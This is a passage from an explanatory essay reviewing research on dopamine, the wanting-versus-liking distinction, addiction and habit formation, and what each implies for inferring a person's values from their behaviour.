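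Berridge and Robinson used a toxin that destroys dopamine cells to test whether dopamine causes pleasure, as most neuroscientists had thought for years. If it does, a rat without dopamine should stop licking its lips at sugar. This work runs from *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) to *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998). Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar water reached their tongues (Robinson and Berridge, 2024, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*).

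These rats' reactions still tracked how good the taste was, so the licking was not only a reflex that had survived the damage. They learned to gape at a sweet taste after it had been paired with illness, and they licked more when they received a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine.

Other experiments increased wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and colleagues describe a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, where an opioid drug doubled or tripled rats' lip-licking in response to sugar. Almost everywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, the same drug made rats eat more without increasing their lip-licking. Amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens made rats work harder for sugar without increasing their lip-licking, but only while a sugar cue was present.

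People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine, yet according to Robinson and Berridge, they give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. The case that taste pleasure can survive without dopamine is therefore strong. Applying this result to most of what people care about requires a further inference, because nobody can measure the pleasure of a friend's company or a growing bank balance from facial expressions.

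### Rats that seek a shock

An animal can also come to want something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020), Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge used a virus to make cells in the central amygdala of rats sensitive to laser light. An electrified rod stuck out of the cage wall, and the laser came on whenever a rat got within two centimetres of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third.

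These rats flinched at each shock as much as the controls did, but then returned to the rod, often to sniff or chew it. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it repeatedly. The rats also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. Anyone who inferred the rats' values from their behaviour would conclude that they valued electric shocks.

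Two findings suggest that the rats weren't simply putting up with the shock to get a laser they enjoyed. The laser didn't draw them to an identical rod without current, as it should have if it was pleasant in itself. And in a follow-up, Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, let rats switch on the laser with no rod present. About 60% did so. The rest ignored it, but they had still taken about 14 shocks a day, compared with about 17 for the rats that worked for the laser and fewer than two for controls.

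Only eleven rats ignored the laser, so the study could have missed a real difference between the groups. The flinching shows that the shocks still hurt, but something about the encounters may also have felt good. There is clearer evidence that the attraction depended on brain state. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off for a day, the number of shocks dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level or less, and it rose again when they turned the laser back on. Stimulating only the cells with the D1 dopamine receptor was enough to produce the attraction.

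### Drugs, drink and gambling

Robinson and Berridge developed these ideas into a theory of addiction called incentive sensitization. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-react, particularly to drug cues, and this change can last for years after they stop. The cues then make them want the drug more and more, even if it gives them no more pleasure than before, or less. In Zhang's model, κ for the drug rises and stays high.

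The theory explains why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Robinson and Berridge don't apply it to everyone who takes drugs. By the figures they cite, only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy drug users in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

In one study their review describes, experienced cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too small to change their heart rate or produce any feeling they could report, and they said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more, although the researcher, Marian Fischman, said "they tell me that they were not choosing cocaine over placebo". In a similar study, opioid users worked for a low dose of morphine that they called placebo, but not for real placebo.

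These studies show that a drug can guide people's choices without their knowing it. They are weaker evidence that the drug gave no pleasure at all, because an effect too faint to report might still have been slightly pleasant.

In *Subjective Responses to Alcohol* (2021), Andrea King and colleagues studied how wanting and liking change as a drinking problem develops. They gave 190 young adult drinkers a placebo and 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, which is about three-quarters of a bottle of wine for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. They repeated the test five and ten years later and kept nearly everyone in the study.

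The results can be read as showing that wanting rose while liking stayed level in people who developed alcohol use disorder, as incentive sensitization predicts. Psychiatric News (2021) also reports the rise in wanting. An editorial in the journal that published the study, *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021), adds that stimulation and euphoria did not decline. But the University of Chicago's headline, *Increase in pleasurable effects of alcohol over time*, suggests that pleasure rose too. The people who liked alcohol most at the start were also among the most likely to develop a problem. The study therefore undermines the idea that problem drinkers have stopped enjoying alcohol, but it isn't a clear example of wanting without liking.

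The man with Parkinson's disease who began to gamble while taking his medication provides another kind of evidence, because the chemical change came before the desire. Drugs like his, called dopamine agonists, lead some patients to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively for the first time in their lives.

The share of patients affected depends on whether researchers count cases at one time or over several years. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in 2010 and found at least one such problem in about 14%. The rate was 17% among those taking an agonist and 7% among those not taking one. In a study published in 2018, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed patients for five years and found that about 46% developed a problem at some point. A figure of "up to 45%" is therefore believable as a total over years of treatment, but is about three times the share of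 patients affected at any one time.

One reason people crave gambling may be that uncertain rewards make cues more attractive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats responded more strongly to a cue that predicted food only some of the time than to one that always did. Slot machines pair uncertain rewards with lights and sounds. *Craving money?* models gambling in a similar way, with craving that grows as a cue gains value from wins, including wins the gambler only watched.

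These compulsions are good evidence that dopamine drugs can create new wants. They don't show that the wants come without pleasure, because prevalence studies count behaviour and don't measure enjoyment. The man may enjoy winning more than he used to.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Rats differ in how strongly cues attract them. When a lever slides out a few seconds before food arrives in a tray, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait. Both learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers treat the lever as something worth having.

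The review by Heck and colleagues reports that the lever triggers a surge of dopamine in well-trained sign-trackers and little or none in goal-trackers. Blocking dopamine prevents rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. Sign-trackers also keep approaching the lever after the food has become less palatable or has stopped coming, and they take up drugs more readily. Goal-trackers are vulnerable to drugs too, because they respond more than sign-trackers do to the surroundings in which they took a drug.

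If people divided up in the same way, a value learner would have reason to trust some people's choices more than others'. The human studies mostly track where people look. Degni and Garofalo (2025), in *Toward a Translational Model of Sex-Associated Pavlovian Phenotypes*, pooled data from 232 people who saw a picture on one part of a screen and then a reward on another. They scored each person's gaze while only the picture was visible:

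index = (time on picture − time on reward location) ÷ total time

Someone who spent 2.4 of 4 seconds on the picture, 0.8 on the empty reward location and 0.8 elsewhere would score 0.4. The top third of scorers counted as sign-trackers and the bottom third as goal-trackers. Women were more often sign-trackers than men, as female rats are compared with males, but the difference in average score was small.

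The method has a serious problem because most of the score seems to reflect the ordinary habit of looking at whatever is on the screen. People scored 0.60 on average when the picture predicted a reward and 0.55 when a picture predicted nothing. Dividing people into thirds also guarantees that some will be labeled sign-trackers and others goal-trackers, even if everyone behaves in much the same way.

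Links to addiction are weak as well. In *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*, Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026) tested 159 young drinkers. They had found in an earlier study that sign-trackers drank more, but this time the groups didn't reliably differ in how much they drank. Sign-trackers looked at pictures of alcohol slightly more than people with intermediate scores did, but no more than goal-trackers did.

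The team also tried to replicate the rat experiment more closely by showing 138 people a picture of a lever that moved with their gaze. The results were inconclusive, possibly because participants earned only points towards badges such as "gold" and "platinum", which are hardly comparable to food for a hungry rat. People may well differ in how strongly cues attract them, but the eye-tracking studies don't yet justify calling anyone a sign-tracker in the sense that applies to rats.

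### Doubts about the split

Critics say that incentive sensitization fits cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on dopamine, but not opioids such as heroin. In one brain-scanning study, a 50-milligram dose of heroin made addicted people euphoric without measurable dopamine release, and a second study by the same group had a similar result. People and rats also tend to prefer heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* argues that no theory in which all drugs reward through dopamine alone can explain this difference.

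In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that the scans are insensitive. The scans follow a radioactive tracer that dopamine pushes off its receptors, and it may take a fivefold rise in dopamine to displace 10% of the tracer. The 8–9% displacement that another team found after giving people morphine is large by that standard. The heroin users had also taken methadone, another opioid, only a day earlier, so tolerance could have hidden any sensitization. The preferred settings may show where people like to take a drug but not why some can't stop.

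This is a fair defence, but it means that we can learn little from a negative scan, and the positive results come from only two studies, neither of which used heroin. For now, the case that sensitization explains opioid addiction rests mainly on animal studies and on the way opioid cues trigger craving. In the morphine study, people with a larger dopamine response reported less of a high, which fits poorly with the idea that dopamine is pleasure.

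A study of music suggests that dopamine does play a part in liking. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people levodopa, which raises dopamine, and risperidone, which blocks it, on separate days. Compared with placebo, music gave them more pleasure on levodopa and less on risperidone.

Defenders of Berridge's view can point out that much of the enjoyment of music lies in anticipation, which is closer to wanting, that risperidone affects serotonin as well as dopamine, and that in other human studies lowering dopamine reduced wanting but not liking. Even so, the claim that dopamine never affects pleasure looks too strong. The evidence that wanting and liking are fully separate is best for simple tastes, and the separation may not hold for pleasures that build up over time.

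"Wanting" is difficult to measure in people. Asking people how much they want something measures ordinary wanting, which involves goals and expectations. Their answers are still useful, since a review that Robinson and Berridge cite found that a one-unit rise in measures of craving and responses to cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use. But people can relapse without feeling any craving. Counting button presses avoids self-report but can't separate attraction from habit, and tracking gaze can't separate attraction from curiosity. The main measures of wanting agree fairly well in rats, but researchers studying people often have only one of them at a time.

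### Liking as a first estimate

If wanting drives behaviour, it isn't obvious why animals should also feel pleasure. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that pleasure is a quick guess at how good something will turn out to be. An animal needs the nutrition in its food to survive, but its gut takes a long time to measure that nutrition. By then the animal has done many other things and can't easily tell which of them led to it. A sweet taste provides an immediate estimate of the food's nutrition.

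Dayan models this with a method from computer science called potential-based shaping, which adds a provisional score, φ (phi), to the prediction error. Leaving out discounting, this gives

δ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose an animal whose learned values are all 0 tries a new fruit, and the sweet taste sets φ to 1 until digestion is complete. At the first bite, δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the animal immediately credits whatever it did to get the fruit. If the fruit is nourishing, the gut signals a reward of 1 just as φ returns to 0, and δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 because the taste predicted the reward correctly. If the fruit has no nutritional value, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels the credit from the first bite.

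Because φ enters only as a difference, whatever it adds is later subtracted. Pleasure speeds up learning but does not affect the values an animal ends up with after enough experience.

Experiments that separate taste from nutrition give this some support. Researchers let an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach, so a bland flavour can come with plenty of calories. Dayan interprets such studies as showing that signals from the gut drive overeating more than taste does. An animal may therefore want a bland food strongly because the food has proved more nutritious than its taste suggests, which is a good reason to want it.

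If Dayan is right, wanting something without liking it isn't always a malfunction, because the wanting may reflect long-run worth that the first taste didn't. This is a problem for treating liking as the final measure of what is good for a person. His argument works less well for the smoker and the gambler. An animal learns the true worth of food only after the food has passed through its gut, whereas nicotine and dopamine agonists act directly on the brain's learning system. These drugs therefore alter the signal that should correct a mistaken first impression.

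## Habits and the test for whether an action still has a goal

A commuter who stops at the same coffee shop every morning may find himself in the queue without feeling the pull that a smoker feels towards a packet on the table. His stop is a habit if the setting triggers it regardless of how much he now values the coffee, and goal-directed if it depends on his wanting coffee and believing that the shop will provide it. Only a goal-directed stop is good evidence that he wants coffee today, so anyone inferring his values needs a way to tell the two apart.

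### How repetition might make a habit

In the usual account, a habit begins as a choice. A commuter in his first weeks at a job wants coffee, sees a shop on the corner and goes in. Each visit strengthens a link in his brain between the setting and going in. Eventually the sight of the corner is enough to make him go in, whether or not he wants coffee. Psychologists call this link a stimulus–response association. It doesn't include the outcome, so it stays the same if the coffee gets worse or his doctor tells him to give up caffeine.

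For a habit to form, the setting has to be stable, because a habit links an action to particular cues. Someone who bought coffee in a different place each day would get plenty of practice, but no single place would come to trigger the purchase.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose a formal version that leaves reward out. In simplified form, each repetition of an action in a given setting changes the strength of the habit, H, as follows:

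H ← H + α(1 − H)

H runs from 0 to 1, and α is a small learning rate. If α is 0.05, H reaches 0.40 after ten visits to the coffee shop and 0.95 after sixty, then hardly changes. Reward affects H only indirectly, because people tend to repeat what has worked. H is therefore even less informative than a cached value, which reflects how good past outcomes were.

### The devaluation test

Habits and goal-directed actions look the same as long as the outcome is worth having. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them with the outcome devaluation test. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less appealing, either by pairing it with illness, as in the cue experiments, or by letting the rat eat its fill. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing no longer produces food. A rat pressing to get the food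 should press less from the start, while a rat pressing out of habit should carry on.

The last stage has to take place without food. If pellets still arrived, the rat would discover that pressing now led to something disgusting, and even a habit would weaken. Researchers also need a comparison, such as a second action that earned a food the rat still likes, because a full and sleepy rat might do less of everything.

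In the classic result, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), moderately trained rats press less for the spoiled food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. But Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that their rats still reacted to devaluation after extensive training, and *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent difficulties in reproducing the pattern in rodents.

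The test also gives stronger evidence for a goal than for a habit. An animal that presses less as soon as the food is spoiled was almost certainly pressing for the food. Continued pressing is a habit only if the animal has no other reason to press. A rat that has been sick has few other reasons, but a student in a psychology experiment may have several.

### One day or three

In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty applied the test to people in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. They recruited 32 volunteers who liked chocolate and corn chips, asked them to fast for six hours and put them in a brain scanner. A pattern on the screen showed which snack was on offer and which button to press. Each second, a snack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming available, and the next press earned it. Half the volunteers did two eight-minute sessions on one day,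 and the others did twelve over three days.

Each volunteer then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant, went back into the scanner, and pressed for three minutes without rewards. Tricomi and colleagues excluded one outlier, which left 16 people in the one-day group and 15 in the three-day group. The one-day group cut back on pressing for the snack they were tired of. The three-day group pressed about as much for that snack as for the other, like overtrained rats.

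De Wit and colleagues then reported five experiments in which extra practice failed to produce habits. In two of them, people learned to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and checked whether people kept pressing a pedal to protect it. Those with 99 practice trials were no more likely to keep pressing than those with six. In a third experiment, with 43 people, the researchers used instructions to make some outcomes worthless, and extra training again had no effect.

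The last two experiments repeated the snack study outside a scanner, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times in training and the three-day group about 8,600 times. Both groups still shifted their pressing away from the snack they had just filled up on. The data were about four times as likely if training length did not affect this shift as if it did.

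Four laboratories then ran the experiment together, with a plan registered in advance. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, tested 306 people and found no effect of training length at any site. The noise and stress of a scanner might still have helped the original volunteers form habits, so Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, put 123 people in a scanner, 61 with short training and 62 with long, and also found no effect. Chance is the simplest explanation for the 2009 result, which came from 31 people, because the studies that found no effect tested 544.

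### Could everyone have formed a habit on the first day?

Pool and colleagues noticed something odd behind their averages. For each person they calculated an index:

index = (change in pressing for the valued snack) − (change in pressing for the devalued snack)

Three invented people illustrate it, with pressing measured in presses per second:

| Person | Valued snack | Devalued snack | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
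| Cuts back | 3 before, 3 after | 3 before, 1 after | 2 |
| Carries on | 3 before, 3 after | 3 before, 3 after | 0 |
| Hardly ever presses | 0.2 before, 0.2 after | 0.2 before, 0 after | 0.2 |

A statistical model divided the 306 participants into 94 who clearly adjusted to the devaluation and 212 who adjusted little or not at all. Most people therefore looked habitual after one day as well as after three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task produces habits so quickly that extra days of training have no further effect. Gera and colleagues found the same kind of split and also concluded that most people in both training groups were responding habitually.

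This is at least arithmetically possible. If each press closes a thousandth of the remaining gap in the habit formula, H reaches 0.85 after one day (1,900 presses) and almost 1 after three (8,600 presses). A short test could easily miss that difference. If each press closes only a ten-thousandth, H reaches about 0.17 after one day and 0.58 after three, and the groups should differ. Studies of rats give some support for fast learning, because rats form habits sooner when rewards become available at unpredictable times, as in the snack task.

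Pool and colleagues also had questionnaires from 199 participants. Those who reported little anxiety and worry seemed to become habitual only with longer training, while those who reported a lot seemed habitual from the first day. Since people who volunteer for scanner studies tend to be less anxious, this difference might explain why Tricomi and colleagues found an effect of training. But the analysis was exploratory, and Gera and colleagues saw only a weak trend in the same direction.

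A much simpler explanation for why people keep pressing for a snack after eating a bowlful is that they still want it. They know nobody will make them eat their winnings on the spot, so they may be collecting for later. Some probably think a high total counts as doing well, and pressing is less dull than lying still for three minutes. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to devalue tobacco by letting smokers smoke their fill. The smokers went on earning cigarettes because they knew they would want them again soon.

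### When the reward costs money

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues tested this explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) by replacing the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds worth equal amounts of money. They recruited 123 students and excluded 16 who hadn't learned which pattern went with which reward. Of the remaining 107, 55 trained for one day, while the other 52 trained for three days and got six times as much practice.

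After training, the students read about a crisis in which one of the two rewards, such as gold, would now reduce their earnings. A loss gives everyone the same reason to stop, whereas fullness varies from person to person, and nobody has a reason to save up a loss for later. The students rated how pleasant they now found gold and diamonds, then did a short test in which no rewards appeared.

Training length again had no effect on how much students adjusted, but this time most adjusted. The same kind of statistical model classed 71 students as responding clearly to the devaluation and 36 as responding less, though most of the 36 had also cut back somewhat. The proportion who clearly adjusted was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), which is the opposite of what a growing habit would produce. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that students with more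 practice were less confused by the announcement.

The students who kept pressing also tended to rate the loss-making reward higher, as if they hadn't fully taken in the message. The correlation between the gap in ratings and the index was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack studies and found that people whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, had also adjusted their pressing less. The correlations were 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. How much people's hunger had fallen made no difference. In the money study, the model had even classed as insensitive some students who never pressed for the loss-making reward during the test. Like the third person in the table, they had barely pressed before, so they had little to cut.

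These correlations are modest. At 0.32, the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in how people ranked on the index (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Ratings are a crude measure, so the true relationship may be stronger, but the evidence doesn't yet show that incomplete devaluation explains every case of continued pressing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues hadn't planned the reanalyses, and they had predicted one group of students where the model found two. They also had no comparison group that ate snacks, so the switch from food to money may have affected the results in some other way.

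A defender of the fast-habit view could add that a warning about losing money makes people stop and think, which might let them override a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the tasks that do detect habits also rely on instructions. But they admit that they can't tell whether their students had formed habits that didn't show, because nobody had to respond quickly. The study is good evidence against the claim that most people in these experiments were acting out of habit after a day, but some of them may have had a weak habit that they suppressed.

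### Changing what the action does

Another way to expose a habit is to leave the reward alone and change whether the action produces it. The effect of an action is the difference it makes to the chance of a reward:

ΔP = P(reward if you press) − P(reward if you don't)

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) first trained people with a reward probability of 0.6 for each second in which they pressed and 0 for each second in which they didn't. The difference between these probabilities, ΔP, was 0.6. Then, without warning, the probability of reward for not pressing rose to 0.9, which made ΔP −0.3. Each block lasted 120 seconds, and at most one press counted per second. After the switch, someone who pressed every second could expect about 72 rewards in a block and someone who never pressed about 108, so anyone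 who wanted rewards should have stopped pressing.

Over three days, each participant practised four times as much with one on-screen shape as with another. In the first experiment, with 50 people, the rate of pressing fell from about 0.9 presses a second to 0.38 for the heavily practised shape and 0.36 for the other. A second experiment, with 57 people, also found no effect of practice. One unplanned comparison in the first experiment had suggested a habit, but the result did not replicate when Molinero and colleagues repeated the comparison with 147 people.

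As in the money study, the people who kept pressing were often mistaken about the situation. Those who still believed that pressing brought rewards pressed most. A goal-directed action depends on a desire and a belief, so a test for habits has to change one of them. The snack studies often failed to change the desire, and this study often failed to change the belief.

### Habits under time pressure

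People can often override a habit if they have a moment to think, so Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) limited the time their participants had to prepare a response. Participants first learned which key to press for each of several symbols, and the researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. In the test, people had to respond exactly on the last of a series of tones, and the symbol appeared at varying times before that tone. With only 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare, people who had practised for days pressed the old key more often than people who had practised briefly. This difference disappeared when they had more time.

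This is the best laboratory evidence that practice builds habits in people, and other groups have reproduced the main pattern. David Luque and colleagues found something similar in a devaluation task. After three days of training, their participants chose correctly but were slower to switch away from heavily practised responses when they had half a second to respond. This slowing did not appear when they had four seconds.

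Rafei and colleagues asked whether time pressure would also make the ordinary devaluation test work. They trained two groups on the same game, about a character called Sam, for six sessions and 1,440 trials in all. Players learned to contact some organisations by phone and others by bike, which let Sam either meet people or enjoy nature. In the test, 29 players learned that Sam had grown bored with one of these rewards, so they should no longer respond to the organisations that led to it. The other 28 learned that two organisations had swapped their preferred form of contact.

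For both groups the researchers calculated a score that is 0 when a player has adapted perfectly and 1 when the player responds as if nothing had changed. These are the estimates for the shortest and longest preparation times:

| What changed | 0.2–0.5 seconds | 1.1–1.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped responses | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Devalued reward | 0.38 | 0.32 |

With more time, players mostly stopped making the old response to the organisations that had swapped. Errors with the devalued reward hardly declined, although one would expect them to if they were fast, automatic responses that people correct when they can. Some players seem not to have known what to avoid. Players' memory for which organisation led to which reward fell from 93% correct in the first session to 79% before the test. They then had a refresher, but those with poorer memories still adapted less. Two players apparently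 did the reverse of the instructions, and the researchers did not check whether players took Sam's boredom seriously.

Rafei and colleagues had no group with brief training, so their experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of following any new rule in a hurry. Hardwick's comparison can, but only for one kind of habit. A player who presses the old key still wants to answer correctly, just as a driver in a hire car who turns on the wipers at a junction still wants to signal. Such habits could lead an observer to underestimate someone's skill, but they hardly bear on what the person values. The most important question for inferring values is whether people keep pursuing things they no longer want, and the laboratory evidence on this in humans is much weaker.

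### Popcorn, water and the gym

Three days of pressing buttons is a poor model of a habit formed over years in the same place. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) studied a habit more like the commuter's by giving cinema-goers free popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. People who usually ate it there ate about as much of the stale as the fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn.

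When regular eaters watched music videos in a meeting room, they too ate less popcorn if it was stale, so they probably weren't just more tolerant of bad popcorn. A second experiment counts against the possibility that they wanted something to do with their hands in the dark, a goal the researchers hadn't measured. When regular eaters had to use their non-dominant hand at the cinema, they ate less stale popcorn than fresh. The awkward movement seems to have interrupted a routine and let their dislike affect how much they ate. The researchers couldn't assign people a history of eating popcorn, but these experiments are still better evidence than the snack task that a familiar setting can keep people consuming something they don't like.

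Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) followed 96 volunteers who each chose a daily action, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, and rated how automatic it felt for 84 days. Many volunteers' ratings climbed quickly and then levelled off, much like H in the formula. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted such a curve well, the median time to get close to the plateau was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254. Times longer than 84 days are projections from the fitted curves.

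Habit formation also depends on the type of action. Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used millions of records of gym visits and of hand-washing by hospital staff, and measured habit by how well the context predicted what each person did. Hand-washing became predictable within weeks, but gym visits took months to become predictable. In *On the Nature and Scope of Habits* (2020), Kiran McCloskey and Blair Johnson report that an action's perceived complexity affects how closely stable settings and rewards are associated with the action becoming automatic.

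If everyday habits take weeks or months to form, sixteen minutes of pressing seems unlikely to produce a full-strength habit, although a laboratory session involves far more repetitions than a week of breakfasts. The field studies also measure how automatic an action feels or how easy it is to predict, which is different from whether it persists when its outcome loses value. Someone may brush their teeth without thinking and still stop at once on hearing that the toothpaste is contaminated, so their brushing would fail the devaluation test for a habit. However, Buyalskaya and colleagues found that the most predictable gym-goers responded least to a programme meant to make people go more often. Their visits may have been habitual, or they may already have been going as often as they wanted to.

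### What a routine reveals about values

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the commuter wants coffee this morning. If the commuter is acting on a goal, he goes into the shop 95% of the time when he wants coffee and 5% of the time when he doesn't. If he is acting out of habit, he goes in 95% of the time whether or not he wants coffee.

An observer who is sure that he acts on goals will become 95% confident that he wants coffee after seeing him go in. For an observer who thinks there is a 70% chance of a habit, the chance that he would go in even if he didn't want coffee is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so seeing him go in should raise the probability that he wants it from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.68), or 58%. If he walks past, the same observer should lower the probability from 50% to about 14%. A break in a routine can therefore be stronger evidence of what someone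 wants now than another day of keeping to it.

A habit is better evidence about the past, because the commuter presumably had some reason for going in when he started, though it may not have been coffee. Suppose he gives up caffeine on his doctor's advice but still stops at the shop every morning. An observer applying the logic of the devaluation test might conclude that he has a leftover habit with no value behind it. But the advice only made caffeine less attractive to him, and he may be ordering decaf or enjoying ten minutes with the barista before a day of meetings.

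Most of the adults in Gershman's shortcut experiment neglected the possibility of habit and expected a traveller to take the shorter road. Researchers using the snack task have probably made the opposite mistake of assuming too much habit. A value learner could make either mistake, and if it assumed too much habit, it would ignore things the person still cares about. Before treating an action as a habit, it would need to check that this particular person knows what has changed and cares about the change, and that he keeps doing the same thing when he has time to think. It could also check whether the commuter still goes in on the barista's day off. If he does, the conversation is less likely to be his reason for going, but he may have other reasons.

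## What dopamine signals and what it says about value

Behaviour often doesn't show whether a person wants something, merely expects it or is acting out of habit. Measuring dopamine, which popular accounts call the brain's reward chemical, wouldn't settle the matter. Researchers disagree about what dopamine signals, but it isn't a record of what an animal or a person cares about under any of the leading accounts. They can now follow its release from moment to moment in mice, but the scans that measure it in people are far too slow for that.

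### A burst that moves from juice to tone

Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys and found that, as training went on, the cells' burst of firing shifted from when the juice arrived to when the signal for it appeared. If the juice then didn't arrive, firing dipped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

The reward prediction error hypothesis is that these bursts and dips are the temporal-difference error, δ. In the tone and juice example, δ also shifts from the juice to the tone, and it turns negative when the juice is missing. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the correspondence exceptional. It is more striking because computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning for their own purposes.

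The bursts also reflect how much an animal wants different amounts of a reward. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compares two gambles that both paid 0.65 millilitres on average. One paid either 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres, and the other paid either 0.1 or 1.2. A simulated learner given the animals' dopamine responses came to value the riskier gamble more, as the animals did in their own choices. This result is probably the best reason to hope that dopamine could reveal preferences.

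The formula matches some recordings, but that doesn't prove that the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether they do, using rats that already knew a sound meant sugar water. The researchers turned on a light together with the sound. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar and leaves no error to learn from. But when the researchers used a laser to activate the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats learned that the light meant sugar. At a learning rate of 0.2, an artificial burst equivalent to an error of 5 would add 1 to the light's value on the first pairing. According to *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, inhibiting these cells can stop natural rewards from reinforcing behaviour.

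The nearest equivalent experiment in people used drugs. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between symbols that differed in how often they paid out money. Volunteers who had taken levodopa, which raises dopamine, chose the better symbol more often than those who had taken haloperidol, which blocks it. The drugs made no such difference when the symbols differed in how often they cost money. So dopamine helps people learn from gains. But this experiment doesn't show that dopamine carries an error signal, because a pill works for hours and can't imitate a burst of dopamine that lasts a fraction of a second.

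Even researchers who think dopamine signals prediction errors now doubt that all of these errors concern reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue came before another. The release reflected errors in predicting the cues, although neither cue had any value yet. In an earlier review, *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) argued that the signal contributes to much more than moving value from a reward to its cue.

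### Teaching and pushing

If dopamine only drives learning, a burst on one trial can affect behaviour only on later trials. If it also creates a motivational pull, as the incentive salience account proposes, a bigger burst should produce more effort immediately. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues looked for this immediate effect in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026), using mice that lick a spout when an odour signals that water is coming.

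On the last day of training, when the mice had little left to learn, they licked more on trials when the odour caused a bigger dopamine burst. The average correlation across 14 mice was 0.33, so the bursts accounted for about a tenth of the variation in licking. This doesn't prove that dopamine caused the licking. A mouse that smelled the odour more clearly on one trial might have had a bigger burst and also expected water more strongly, and the expectation could have made it lick.

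To get round this problem, Hennig and colleagues examined spontaneous peaks in dopamine between trials, when there was no odour. Licking increased in the quarter of a second after a peak, and more so after bigger peaks. But the effect disappeared in a phase of the experiment when a second odour signalled extra water. In another laboratory's experiment, stimulating dopamine cells during a cue that never led to a reward produced little licking. Dopamine therefore seems to add to the motivation that comes from what the animal already expects, and it can do this while also teaching. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar division in rats. Mesolimbic dopamine pathways mattered when a cue prompted the rats to seek a reward, but not when they went to collect it.

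### An error about actions

Dopamine may carry quite different information in different parts of the brain. Most of the recordings described so far come from the cells that produce it or from the nucleus accumbens. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, instead recorded dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum, a large structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Their mice heard a mix of tones and had to go to one side if most were low and to the other if most were high.

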